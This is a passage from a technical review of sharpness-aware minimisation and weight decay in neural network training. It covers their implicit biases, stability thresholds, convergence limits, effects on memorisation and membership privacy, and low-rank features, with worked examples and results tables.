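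They prove that SAM lowers the trace of the Hessian instead when each example gets its own perturbation (1-SAM). In their setting, the network outputs a single number and fits every example exactly. The loss on one example then curves in only one direction, so the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian equals the trace. SAM lowers this eigenvalue for one randomly chosen example at a time, which on average lowers the mean of the examples' traces. That mean is the trace of the Hessian of the full loss.

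Neither theorem covers the way people normally use SAM, where a group of perhaps 32 to 128 examples shares each perturbation. The argument requires each group's gradient to line up with the steepest direction of that group's loss. If two groups have different steepest directions, no setting of the weights can satisfy this for both. Wen and colleagues leave this case open, and their result for single examples does not directly cover classifiers with many outputs.

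They also distinguish explicit from implicit biases. A bias is explicit if every optimiser that successfully minimises the stated objective shares it, as with the preference for small weights under weight decay. SAM's preference for a low λmax is implicit, because it comes from the particular update and not from the gradient-direction loss that the update approximates. We therefore cannot work out what SAM does, including what it can fit, from its objective alone.

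### Bouncing across the valley

On a quadratic loss, SAM with a fixed step size never settles at the minimum. Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, prove that from almost any starting point it ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum along the steepest direction, at a distance on either side of

ηρλmax / (2 − ηλmax).

In the earlier example, L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²) with η and ρ both 0.05, this distance is about 0.0167. At w = (0.0167, 0), SAM moves uphill to (0.0667, 0), where the gradient is 0.667. A step of 0.05 times this gradient takes w₁ from 0.0167 to −0.0167, and the next step brings it back. Any error in w₂ shrinks by about 6.5% per step, so only the oscillation along the steep direction remains. SAM can jump away from a point that is almost at the minimum, because the perturbation has the same length however small the gradient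 is.

Bartlett and colleagues explain why SAM ends up oscillating along the direction of greatest curvature. If we flip the sign of the weights at every second step, SAM's path becomes ordinary gradient descent on a different function. That function has a stationary point corresponding to oscillation along each eigenvector of the Hessian, but only the one for the largest eigenvalue is stable.

Real losses are not quadratic, and the curvature λ across a valley varies along its floor. At a distance d up the side, the loss is about ½λd². If λ grows in one direction along the valley, the loss at a fixed d also rises in that direction, with a slope of ½d² times the rate at which λ changes. For SGD, this slope disappears as the weights reach the floor, where d = 0. SAM takes its final gradient at least a distance ρ up the side, so some of the slope always remains, and stepping against it moves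 the weights towards the wider part of the valley.

Here are two steps of SAM on the two-weight model, with η = ρ = 0.1 and a start near the unbalanced fit (2, 0.5):

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Product w₁w₂ | Imbalance w₁² − w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.510 | 1.020 | 3.740 |
| 1 | 1.986 | 0.464 | 0.921 | 3.730 |
| 2 | 1.996 | 0.519 | 1.036 | 3.716 |

The product jumps from one side of 1 to the other. Meanwhile the imbalance, which is zero at the flattest fit, shrinks by about 0.3% per step, so it takes more than 200 steps to halve. Gradient descent with very small steps would not change the imbalance.

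Bartlett and colleagues prove that SAM's update splits into two parts near a smooth minimum, once the weights are oscillating. The larger part produces the oscillation, and the smaller part moves the weights down the gradient of λmax. This gradient involves third derivatives of the loss, which would take a lot of computation to calculate directly, but SAM follows it using only two ordinary gradients per step.

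### The edge of stability

The step size η also limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. On a quadratic loss, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is more than 2/η, the weights move away from the minimum. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the largest curvature, λmax, often rises during ordinary full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, known as the edge of stability, and then hovers there.

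Long and Bartlett (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, derive the equivalent threshold for SAM. SAM's stronger pull along a direction of curvature λ, by the factor 1 + ρλ/‖g‖, changes the condition for stability from ηλ < 2 to

ηλ(1 + ρλ/‖g‖) < 2,

and solving for λ gives

λ < (‖g‖/2ρ) · [√(1 + 8ρ/(η‖g‖)) − 1].

With η = ρ = 0.1, gradient descent becomes unstable at a curvature of 20. SAM becomes unstable at 10 when the gradient has length 1, at 4 when it has length 0.1, and at about 1.4 when it has length 0.01. SAM's threshold therefore falls as gradients shrink during training.

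Long and Bartlett tested this on a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small transformer trained to predict characters in Shakespeare. On MNIST with ρ = 0.1, λmax was about a tenth of its value under gradient descent. The three largest eigenvalues were also very close together, consistent with the more even spectrum that Foret and colleagues had measured. On the CIFAR-10 subset, the eigenvalues were several orders of magnitude below 2/η. In all three tasks λmax stayed close to SAM's predicted edge, although the transformer measurements were noisier.

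SAM reached this lower curvature without a much higher training loss. Its final loss was similar to gradient descent's on MNIST, and lower on the CIFAR-10 subset at the larger step sizes. The transformer took longer to reach a given loss with SAM but finished at a similar level. Long and Bartlett ran each combination of settings once and discarded runs that diverged.

The match between λmax and SAM's edge is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edge depends on the gradient. In the steady oscillation on a quadratic loss, λmax lies on the edge whatever its value. With λmax = 10 and η = ρ = 0.05, for example, the oscillation keeps the gradient's norm at 0.167, which puts the edge at 10 even though the curvature has not fallen. The direct comparison with gradient descent is therefore better evidence that SAM finds flatter regions.

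### When in training does SAM make its choice?

In Long and Bartlett's experiments, SAM moved into regions of low curvature early, while the training loss was still high. This might suggest that SAM steers the network towards a good region at the start and that any optimiser could then complete the training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by switching between SAM and ordinary training at different points.

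On CIFAR-100, networks that used SAM for up to the first 70% of training and then switched to ordinary training generalised no better than networks that never used it. Starting with ordinary training and using SAM for only about the last 10% clearly reduced the test error, although this experiment used a larger radius than the standard one. Switching away from SAM for the last 10% did little harm, so a network can keep the benefit for a while once SAM has nearly converged.

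Test error changed gradually with the switching point, which suggests that the runs did not end in entirely separate basins. They checked this on CIFAR-10 by measuring the training loss along a straight line between the weights from ordinary training and the weights after the late switch to SAM. The loss did not rise to a barrier in between, so SAM had found a better solution in the same basin that ordinary training had already reached.

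Zhou and colleagues found that using SAM for only the last few epochs gives nearly the same test error as using it throughout. They also measured λmax in these runs, and it dropped sharply with even a short final period of SAM, to about the level of full SAM training. When they reversed the order and switched from SAM to SGD, the final networks were clearly sharper and less accurate than those trained with SAM to the end, even if SAM was used for the first 80% of training.

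These results are compatible with SAM lowering curvature early in training if SGD can later undo this. SGD remains stable at higher curvature than SAM does, so a network that leaves the flat region SAM found can become sharper again. Zhou and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation, but they compare the final networks and do not establish how the sharpening happens.

Zhou and colleagues explain the fast effect of late SAM in terms of stability. Let S be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian at a minimum. According to earlier work that they cite, SGD can remain at the minimum only if S ≤ K. The limit K equals B/(η²γ), where B is the batch size and γ measures how closely the noise in the gradients lines up with the curved directions. For SAM they prove the stricter condition

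S(1 + ρ²S/(η²K)) ≤ K.

The ratio of the two limits depends only on ρ/η. SAM's limit on S is 62% of SGD's if ρ = η, and about 10% if ρ = 10η. (The analysis uses a perturbation of ρg, so these values of ρ are not comparable with the usual default of 0.05.) Training schedules usually reduce η towards the end, which widens the difference between the two limits if ρ stays the same. This may be part of why SAM has so much effect late in training.

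Experiments suggest that SGD usually ends close to its own stability limit. A minimum that is only just stable for SGD is unstable for SAM, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss at first grows exponentially after the switch from SGD to SAM. They argue that the weights stay in the same valley because its sides are less curved higher up, where SAM becomes stable again. SAM then converges to a flatter part of the valley floor. In their experiments, the training loss jumped after the switch, and they too found no barrier between the solutions before and after it. The curvature gradually increased along the line from SAM's solution to SGD's.

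This escape is a different process from the slow drift that Wen and colleagues analyse. A drift that takes thousands of steps does not easily explain a change within one to five epochs, although the theory leaves out constant factors that could make the drift faster. The stability argument explains the speed better, but it assumes a squared loss, and its proof that the weights remain in the valley covers only a model with one weight and gradients from the full dataset. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory does not explain why SAM has so little lasting effect early in training.

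## Can a network trained with SAM still fit its training data?

With a radius of the usual size, SAM only slightly reduces how closely a network fits its training data, even though it leaves sharp minima where SGD would stay. Representational capacity stays the same, because SAM does not change the architecture. Effective capacity also stays high, because networks trained with SAM reach zero training error and, given enough time, start to fit wrong labels too. However, they end with a slightly higher training loss, and a very large radius can prevent them from learning much at all. In *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found more memorisation of single examples with SAM than with SGD.

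### Exact fits under squared loss

Suppose a network with weights w gives the output f(w, x) for the input x, and the loss is ½(f(w, x) − y)². The gradient for that example is

(f(w, x) − y) ∇f(w, x).

If the network fits every example exactly, the first factor of each example's gradient is zero, so the gradient is zero too. The unnormalised version of SAM perturbs the weights by ρg, where g is the gradient. At an exact fit this perturbation is zero, so the gradient stays zero and SAM makes no update. This holds however many examples share a perturbation, because each example's gradient is zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that in such problems, any difference in generalisation between SAM and ordinary training must come from which exact fit each method reaches.

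This argument shows that SAM can stay at an exact fit, but not that it will reach one. If the minimum is sharp, a small disturbance may push the weights away from it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also prove that unnormalised SAM reaches the lowest possible training loss, assuming that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum and that the step size and radius shrink during training.

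Classifiers usually train with a different loss, cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Its gradient is zero only if p is exactly 1, which would require infinitely large outputs. Therefore, no finite weights fit the data exactly in the sense the argument requires.

A linear classifier shows that SAM's perturbation of the weights need not stop it from fitting the training data. With two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−z)), where the margin z is positive if the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. If each example has its own perturbation (1-SAM), the worst one lowers the margin by ρ‖x‖, whatever the weights are. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, scaling those weights up makes every margin as large as we like, so the loss under the worst perturbation goes to zero along with the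 ordinary loss. SAM also gives a larger gradient towards fitting the data. At a margin of 5, with a perturbation that lowers it by 0.5, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is 64% larger than in ordinary training. In a deep network, the effect of a perturbation depends on the weights, so the result does not carry over directly.

### Why SAM may stop short of the minimum

The usual version of SAM scales the perturbation to length ρ. The perturbation's direction is undefined where the gradient is zero, so software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The perturbation is then zero at an exact fit, so SAM would stay there if it started there, but it may not settle there from nearby.

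Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give the example of minimising the loss ½x² from x = 2, with step size 1 and ρ = 0.1. Gradient descent reaches the minimum at 0 in one step. SAM first moves uphill to 2.1, where the gradient is 2.1, then applies that gradient at x = 2 and lands at −0.1. After that it jumps between −0.1 and 0.1 forever, which is the bouncing that Bartlett and colleagues analysed. With the unnormalised perturbation, x goes from 2 to −0.2, 0.02, −0.002 and so on, converging to zero.

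More generally, if the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, Adly and Le can guarantee progress with normalised SAM only while the gradient is longer than Lρ. The example reaches this limit exactly, so no general proof can remove it. Their remedy keeps the usual radius ρ while the gradient is large and makes the perturbation proportional to the gradient once the gradient is small. With this rule, the gradient goes to zero.

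Si and Yun (2023) analysed normalised SAM with a fixed radius ρ in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*. The title is stronger than their results, because they prove that SAM does approach the minimum when the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped), the gradients come from the full dataset, and the step size is smaller for longer runs. When the loss is not convex, or when the gradients come from random batches, their guarantees leave a remainder of order ρ². They construct examples in which this remainder is unavoidable.

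One of these examples has a single weight x and two kinds of batch. If ρ = 0.6, two-thirds of the batches have a loss with a hilltop at x = 0.7, and the rest have a loss with a valley at x = 0.28. The average loss is a bowl with its minimum at 0. At x = 0.5, a hilltop batch should move the weight left, away from the top. But SAM first steps uphill by 0.6, over the top to 1.1, and uses the gradient there. That gradient has the opposite sign, so the update moves the weight right, towards the hilltop. A weight that starts between 0.1 and 1.3 stays in that interval, so it never reaches the minimum.

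The two kinds of batch in this example have their minima in different places, so no value of x could fit both. This conflict does not arise in a network large enough to fit all its training examples at once. The example is a good reason to distrust general guarantees of convergence, but it is weaker evidence on whether SAM can fit CIFAR-10.

The loss that remains may also be very small. On a quadratic loss with curvature 10 and η = ρ = 0.05, SAM's bouncing leaves a loss of about 0.0014. Reducing the step size η to 0.005 lowers this to about 0.000008, and most training schedules reduce the step size towards the end. In a test by Adly and Le on a nonconvex function of five variables, normalised SAM with ρ = 0.001 ended about 0.000002 above the lowest known value. These errors in the fit are slight, as is the error in the two-weight model, where SAM's exact objective is lower at a product of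 0.995 than at 1. A classifier can have a small remaining loss and still label every training example correctly.

### Training for 1,000 epochs

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether this happens by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, five times as long as in many of the experiments described above.

| | Standard training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.0013 | 0.0034 |
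| Test error | 4.75% | 3.94% |

SAM's final training loss was about 2.6 times as high, but both losses were tiny. A loss of 0.0013 on an example means the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.87%, and a loss of 0.0034 means 99.66%. The CIFAR-100 runs followed the same pattern. For both methods, test error at the end of training was within 0.1 points of its best value, so the long training did no noticeable harm.

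Unnormalised SAM also reached zero training error, at a similar speed, with a test error of 4.15%. The two versions of SAM have very different convergence guarantees, but this hardly affected the results here. The best radius differed between them, so anyone who switches versions has to tune it again.

These runs used true labels, which a network can fit partly by learning real patterns. Wrong labels are a harder test and closer to the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion replaced 60% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with random ones and kept them fixed during training. Networks trained with SAM generalised noticeably better than those given standard training, but later in training they also started to fit the wrong labels, and their test error rose as they did. The same happened with unnormalised SAM.

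They conclude that SAM "can easily overfit" and needs early stopping when labels are noisy. This means ending training before the network has fitted the noise, either by watching the validation error or by limiting the number of epochs. SAM seems to fit wrong labels more slowly, but Foret and colleagues' good results with noisy labels do not show that it is unable to fit them, because they trained for only 200 epochs.

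### When the radius is too large

If the radius is too large, a network trained with SAM can also learn very little. Foret and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with different radii and shares of wrong labels. The table gives some of their error rates on validation images with correct labels.

| Radius ρ | 40% wrong labels | 60% wrong labels | 80% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.2% | 52.3% | 73.5% |
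| 0.05 | 25.6% | 47.1% | 21.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.0% | 8.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.2 | 7.4% | 23.3% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 80.1% | 89.9% |

The original caption labels these figures as accuracies, but they must be errors. SGD's test accuracies in the same experiments were 68.8%, 48.2% and 26.2%, which correspond to errors of 31.2%, 51.8% and 73.8%. These errors almost match the row for ρ = 0. Also, if the figures were accuracies, SAM would have done best with the largest radius and the most noise.

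Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, so the network trained with ρ = 0.5 and 80% wrong labels learned almost nothing useful. With the same labels and ρ = 0, the network classified 26.5% of the validation images correctly. The large radius therefore seems to have kept the network from learning even the correct labels. This is an inference, because the table does not include training error.

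The largest radius that still helps also depends on the data. A radius of 0.1 gave the lowest error with 60% wrong labels, but a much higher error than 0.05 with 80% wrong labels. Foret and colleagues used 0.05 in the 80% case because it made convergence more stable.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found that SAM also hindered convergence in a small network with one hidden layer, especially at a high radius ρ. They switched it off halfway through training to let the network converge fully. Whether SAM preserves the ability to fit the training data therefore depends on ρ. A strong enough perturbation can stop a network from fitting its data, as would a strong enough penalty of almost any kind.

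### Fewer independent features

SAM also constrains how a network represents its inputs. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. Many of these numbers may vary together, so the list can contain much less independent information than its length suggests. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured this independent information by the feature rank, the smallest number of principal components (directions of greatest variation) that account for 99% of the variance across examples.

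They compared published networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with and without SAM. The networks were vision transformers of several sizes and an MLP-Mixer, an image network built from fully connected layers.

| Network | Where in the network | Rank without SAM | Rank with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (medium-sized transformer) | halfway | 412 | 346 |
| | last block | 680 | 617 |
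| ViT-L/16 (larger transformer) | halfway | 387 | 250 |
| | three-quarters | 595 | 314 |
| | last block | 903 | 820 |
| Mixer-B/16 | halfway | 425 | 369 |
| | three-quarters | 301 | 477 |
| | last block | 695 | 620 |

The rank was lower with SAM in 14 of their 15 comparisons. The exception was the Mixer network, three-quarters of the way through.

The small network shows how this can happen without a loss of fit. It had 100 hidden units and was trained on 20 examples to imitate a network with three hidden units. Its features had rank 19 with standard training, almost one dimension per example, but rank 4 with SAM, close to the size of the network it was imitating. At the largest radius, 0.6, only 10 of the 100 hidden units responded to any training example, because SAM had pushed the inputs of the others below zero, where this type of unit outputs zero. The weights grew as the radius increased,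 which is the opposite of what weight decay does.

The mechanism is less clear in larger networks. After training with SAM at the same radius, 77% of the units in the last block of a ResNet-18 were active on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% after standard training. In a transformer, the number of active units did not fall, and most of the reduction in rank came from the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an image.

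A lower rank gives the later layers fewer independent features to work with, but it does not necessarily reduce what they can fit. A network needs few independent features to tell ten classes apart if they are the right ones. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used intermediate features from networks trained on one image dataset to classify images from another, the features from networks trained with SAM gave lower error.

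The lower rank is probably not why SAM generalises better either. In experiments with ASAM, a variant that adapts the perturbation to the scale of the weights, the rank fell from 5,048 without a perturbation to 4,699 at a moderate radius and 4,383 at a large one. Across the same settings, test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.29% to 6.38%, then rose to 10.64%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also forced a low rank directly by inserting a narrow layer at the end of networks that match images with captions. This changed one retrieval error from 23.3% to 22.7% and the other from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM lowered the same two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points. The researchers describe the low rank as a useful side effect of SAM.

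### Does SAM memorise more?

Kim and colleagues computed Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores for SAM on CIFAR-100 and compared them with the published scores for SGD. This account is based on the January 2026 version of their paper.

With SAM, fewer examples had scores near zero, and the scores were spread more evenly over the rest of the range. Many images scored higher under SAM than under SGD. The increase was not concentrated at the top of the range, where mislabelled or meaningless images would be expected. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that SAM memorises unusual but valid examples rather than noise. Among the photographs of tigers, those that SAM memorised more included close-ups of heads, tigers in water and several tigers together. Images with high scores under both methods often had odd details that would not help classify other photographs, such as shiny paws against a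 black background.

They then measured the influence of single training images on test images, which is the drop in the probability of a correct answer on the test image when the training image is left out of training. With SGD, only a narrow set of the most memorised training images had high influence. Images with memorisation scores between about 0.6 and 0.85 also had considerable influence with SAM.

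Kim and colleagues then sorted the test images into five groups by how evenly this influence was spread. A test image is typical of its class if many training images each contribute a little to its prediction, and atypical if a few contribute most of it. For example, a yellow tiger was in the most typical group and a white tiger in the least typical. Images in the least typical group often had a near-duplicate in the training set. SAM was clearly more accurate than SGD on that group, while SGD was very slightly better on the most typical one. SAM's overall gain therefore came mostly from atypical images.

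This fits Feldman's long-tail argument and goes against the view that SAM generalises better because it memorises less. But the scores for SAM and SGD came from separate sets of training runs by different researchers, so differences in the training settings could account for part of the increase. Kim and colleagues also place the increase in the lower part of the range in one passage but in the middle in another.

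However, Zixiang Chen and colleagues proved in 2023 that SAM suppresses the memorisation of noise in a model where each input combines a useful signal with random noise, according to *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025). After enough training for both SAM and SGD to learn the signal, the amount of noise that SAM has memorised stays below a constant, while the corresponding limit for SGD grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. SAM's perturbation cancels the network units' response to the noise, so the gradient at the shifted point does not reinforce it.

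The two results are compatible if SAM learns less from meaningless noise and more from rare patterns. In the theoretical model, everything apart from the shared signal is noise, so there are no rare but informative examples such as white tigers. The memorisation score alone does not separate noise from rare patterns, since a mislabelled photograph and a rare but informative one can both score highly. Kim and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but it relies on where the scores fall in the range and on their inspection of particular images.

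### Privacy

If a network retains more about its training examples, an outsider may find it easier to tell which examples it was trained on. With medical records, for example, belonging to the training set can itself reveal something about a patient. Earlier work had linked this exposure to a large generalisation gap, so one might expect a method that generalises better to reduce it.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite. The table shows how often a strong statistical test correctly identified whether an example was in the training set. Guessing would be right half the time.

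| Dataset | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SAM | Membership identified, SGD | Membership identified, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 93.1% | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 76.5% | 77.4% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Texas-100 (hospital records) | 46.9% | 49.2% | 71.3% | 72.0% |

Exposure was higher with SAM than with SGD on all four datasets, though the differences were small, between 0.7 and 2.5 points. Other tests gave the same result in nearly every case, and two other methods designed to find flat minima also mostly showed higher exposure than SGD. On EyePACS, a medical image dataset, a simpler test correctly identified whether an image was in the training data 73.4% of the time with SGD and 77.1% with SAM.

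They also built an optimiser that looks for sharp minima. On CIFAR-100, the simpler privacy test was right 59.7% of the time for this optimiser, 77.2% for SGD and 79.1% for SAM. Their test accuracies were 76.1%, 80.3% and 81.6% respectively. The sharp optimiser's lower exposure could reflect a trade-off between flatness and privacy, or it could be entirely due to a looser fit to the training data.

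SAM's higher exposure may come from how the network treats unseen examples. Networks trained with SGD more often made extremely confident predictions, right or wrong, on images outside the training set. Those images look like training examples, because networks are usually very confident about the examples they were trained on. Networks trained with SAM made fewer of these predictions, so their training examples were easier to recognise.

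Kim and colleagues support this with a theorem about linear models that fit their training data exactly. They represent SGD by the exact fit with the smallest squared length ‖w‖², and SAM by the one that minimises

‖w‖² + c wᵀΣw,

where Σ describes how the inputs vary and c is a small positive number. The extra term penalises weights that make the output vary a lot from one input to another. Both solutions give the same outputs on the training data, but the SAM-like solution gives less variable outputs on new data.

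In the earlier example, a model had to satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2. Suppose new inputs have a variance of 4 in their first number and 1 in their second. The shortest fit, (1, 1), gives outputs with a variance of 5. With c = 1, the penalised fit is about (0.57, 1.43), and its outputs have a variance of about 3.3. Both fits output 2 on the training example.

The theorem shows how less variable outputs would expose the training set, but it assumes that SAM produces them rather than deriving this from SAM's updates. If SAM starts from zero and fits the training data exactly in a linear model, it finds the solution with the smallest weight norm, as SGD does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that all gradient-based methods share this bias in linear models.

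In the linear model, both solutions fit the training examples equally well and differ only in their behaviour on new inputs, so greater privacy exposure does not require greater memorisation. The privacy results are therefore weaker evidence than the memorisation scores that SAM memorises more.

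## How does weight decay limit what a network fits?

Unnormalised SAM can stay at an exact fit under squared loss, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even when the network has no error left to correct. Training therefore settles where this shrinkage balances the gradient of the training loss. In simple models this worsens the fit by a calculable amount. In deep networks the effect is often too small to notice, and moderate weight decay can even improve the fit.

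### Two definitions

The older form of weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, so training minimises

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where λ sets the strength. (Some papers write λ‖w‖², which doubles the strength for the same λ.) The gradient of the penalty is λw, so a step of SGD with step size η becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.005% per step. If the gradient of the loss were zero, the weights would halve in about 14,000 steps.

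Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) shows that the two methods are equivalent for plain SGD. They differ for the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by a running measure of the gradient's recent size. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and λ = 0.1, but the first weight's gradient is typically around 10 and the second's around 1. The penalty adds 0.1 to each gradient, which becomes about 0.01 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second after the division. The penalty therefore shrinks the first weight ten times more slowly, only because its gradients are larger.

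AdamW, the decoupled version, takes Adam's step on the loss alone and then subtracts ηλw, so every weight shrinks at the same rate. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for language models. AdamW uses smaller step sizes, so this decay is weaker than a direct comparison with the 0.0005 above suggests. At η = 0.001, it removes 0.01% of each weight per step. The penalty and decoupled forms also differ for SGD with momentum, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes, because the penalty's gradient enters the running average and affects later steps.

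### The textbook account

A penalty on the weights acts like a limit on their norm. Suppose w* minimises the penalised loss. Any weights with a smaller norm have a smaller penalty, so if they also had a lower training loss, their penalised loss would be lower than that of w*, which is impossible. So w* has the lowest training loss within a ball of radius ‖w*‖ around zero. A larger penalty coefficient λ gives a smaller ball.

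In a linear model, the radius of the ball limits the Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a model can fit random ±1 labels. If ‖w‖ is at most B, the best average agreement between random labels σᵢ and the outputs w·xᵢ on n inputs is

B · ‖(1/n) Σ σᵢxᵢ‖.

The random signs mostly cancel, so this averages at most BR/√n, where R is the length of the longest input. Halving B halves this limit and tightens generalisation bounds that use it. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) that such bounds suggest weight decay can be enough for good generalisation, but not that it is necessary.

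Ridge regression, which is linear regression with this penalty, shows which parts of the fit the penalty weakens most. If d is a singular value of the input matrix, moving the weights by 1 in the corresponding direction changes the outputs by a vector of length d. When the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the penalty has the same factor of ½, ridge regression reproduces a fraction d²/(d² + λ) of the labels' component along that vector. The sum of these fractions, called the effective degrees of freedom, measures how closely the fitted values follow the labels, whatever the labels are.

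| d² | Fraction fitted, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 4 | 2.49 | 1.51 |

The model has four weights in every column, but with λ = 1 it behaves as if it had about two and a half. Most of the reduction comes from directions in which the inputs hardly vary, because fitting anything there takes large weights. To change the outputs by 1, the weights must move by about 3.2 in the weakest direction but only 0.1 in the strongest. The penalty makes an exact fit impossible for almost every set of labels, but it doesn't remove any direction completely.

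### Penalising a product of weights

The two-weight model, with output w₁w₂ and target 1, is closer to a deep network because its weights multiply each other. With weight decay, its loss is

½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives w₁ = w₂ and w₁w₂ = 1 − λ, if λ is less than 1. At λ = 0.1, both weights are about 0.949, their product is 0.9, and the training loss is 0.005. Weight decay therefore leads to the balanced solution, as SAM does, but the output is a tenth below the target. If λ is 1 or more, the only minimum has both weights at zero, so the model's output is also zero.

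SAM's exact worst-case objective also reduces the fit in this model. Its best product is 1 − ρ²/2, so a radius of about 0.45 reduces the fit as much as weight decay with λ = 0.1, and SAM's default radius of 0.05 reduces it as much as λ = 0.00125. This equivalent λ is larger than the weight decay of 0.0001 that Foret and colleagues used on ImageNet, but a toy model is weak evidence of how much either method reduces the fit in a real network.

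Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) analyse the same effect for matrices in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. They prove that if a network multiplies two weight matrices, penalising the squared size of each has the same local minima as penalising the sum of the singular values of their product. Penalising that sum tends to set small singular values to zero, which lowers the product's rank (the number of independent directions it can pass on).

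In a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, weight decay of strength λ reduces each singular value s of the linear map that best fits the data to s − λ, or to zero if s is smaller than λ. If the network had a single weight matrix instead of a product of two, the same penalty would only divide each singular value by 1 + λ. The table shows the result for five singular values with λ = 0.5.

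| | Singular values | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 5 |
| Penalty on a single matrix | 0.67, 0.53, 0.40, 0.27, 0.13 | 5 |
| Penalty on two matrices that multiply | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 3 |

With the product, then, the trained network ignores the weaker patterns in the data altogether.

### Normalisation layers

Much of this reasoning fails in networks with normalisation layers, which include most modern image classifiers. Batch normalisation rescales the input to each unit so that it has a fixed mean and variance over the batch. Multiplying all the weights that feed the unit by 10 or 0.1 therefore leaves its output unchanged. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, points out that a penalty on these weights can't make the function simpler. The network can compute the same function with weights as small as we like,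 so confining them to a ball around zero doesn't rule out any functions.

The size of the weights still affects how fast the function changes during training. Doubling the norm of the weight vector halves the norm of the gradient, and a step of a given length also turns the vector through half the angle. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖², which weight decay raises by shrinking the weights.

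We can work out where this process settles. The loss doesn't change when the weights grow or shrink in proportion, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector and every step makes the vector longer. Write the length of the gradient as c/‖w‖. Each step then adds η²c²/‖w‖² to the squared norm, while weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two balance when

‖w‖⁴ = ηc²/(2λ), which gives η/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ)/c.

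Making the weight decay coefficient λ four times larger doubles the effective learning rate. (Van Laarhoven's paper gives the dependence as √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate, but its formulas imply √(ηλ).) Without weight decay, the weight norm keeps growing and the effective learning rate falls towards zero.

In van Laarhoven's experiments with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, as expected if only the product ηλ matters. Resetting the weights to norm 1 after every step meant that the strength of the decay had almost no effect, except at large values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that without weight decay, the effective learning rate in a batch-normalised network fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs. The schedule of effective learning rates explained nearly all of the benefit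 of weight decay for generalisation.

If no normalisation layer follows a set of weights, as is often true of the final layer, their scale still affects the output. Weight decay can therefore limit the network's function by keeping those weights small.

### Changing the path of training

D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay mainly changes the training dynamics, even in networks where rescaling the weights changes the function. They trained a ResNet-18 on between 10,000 and 5 million CIFAR-like images, using the same total computation each time. On the smallest set, the network saw every image 500 times. When the network made many passes over the data, it reached zero training error with or without weight decay, but weight decay still lowered the test error.

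They also compared runs that started with different learning rates. Some ended with the same weight norm and training loss, and so the same value of the penalised objective, but had different test errors. A smaller norm or a looser fit therefore can't explain the difference in test error.

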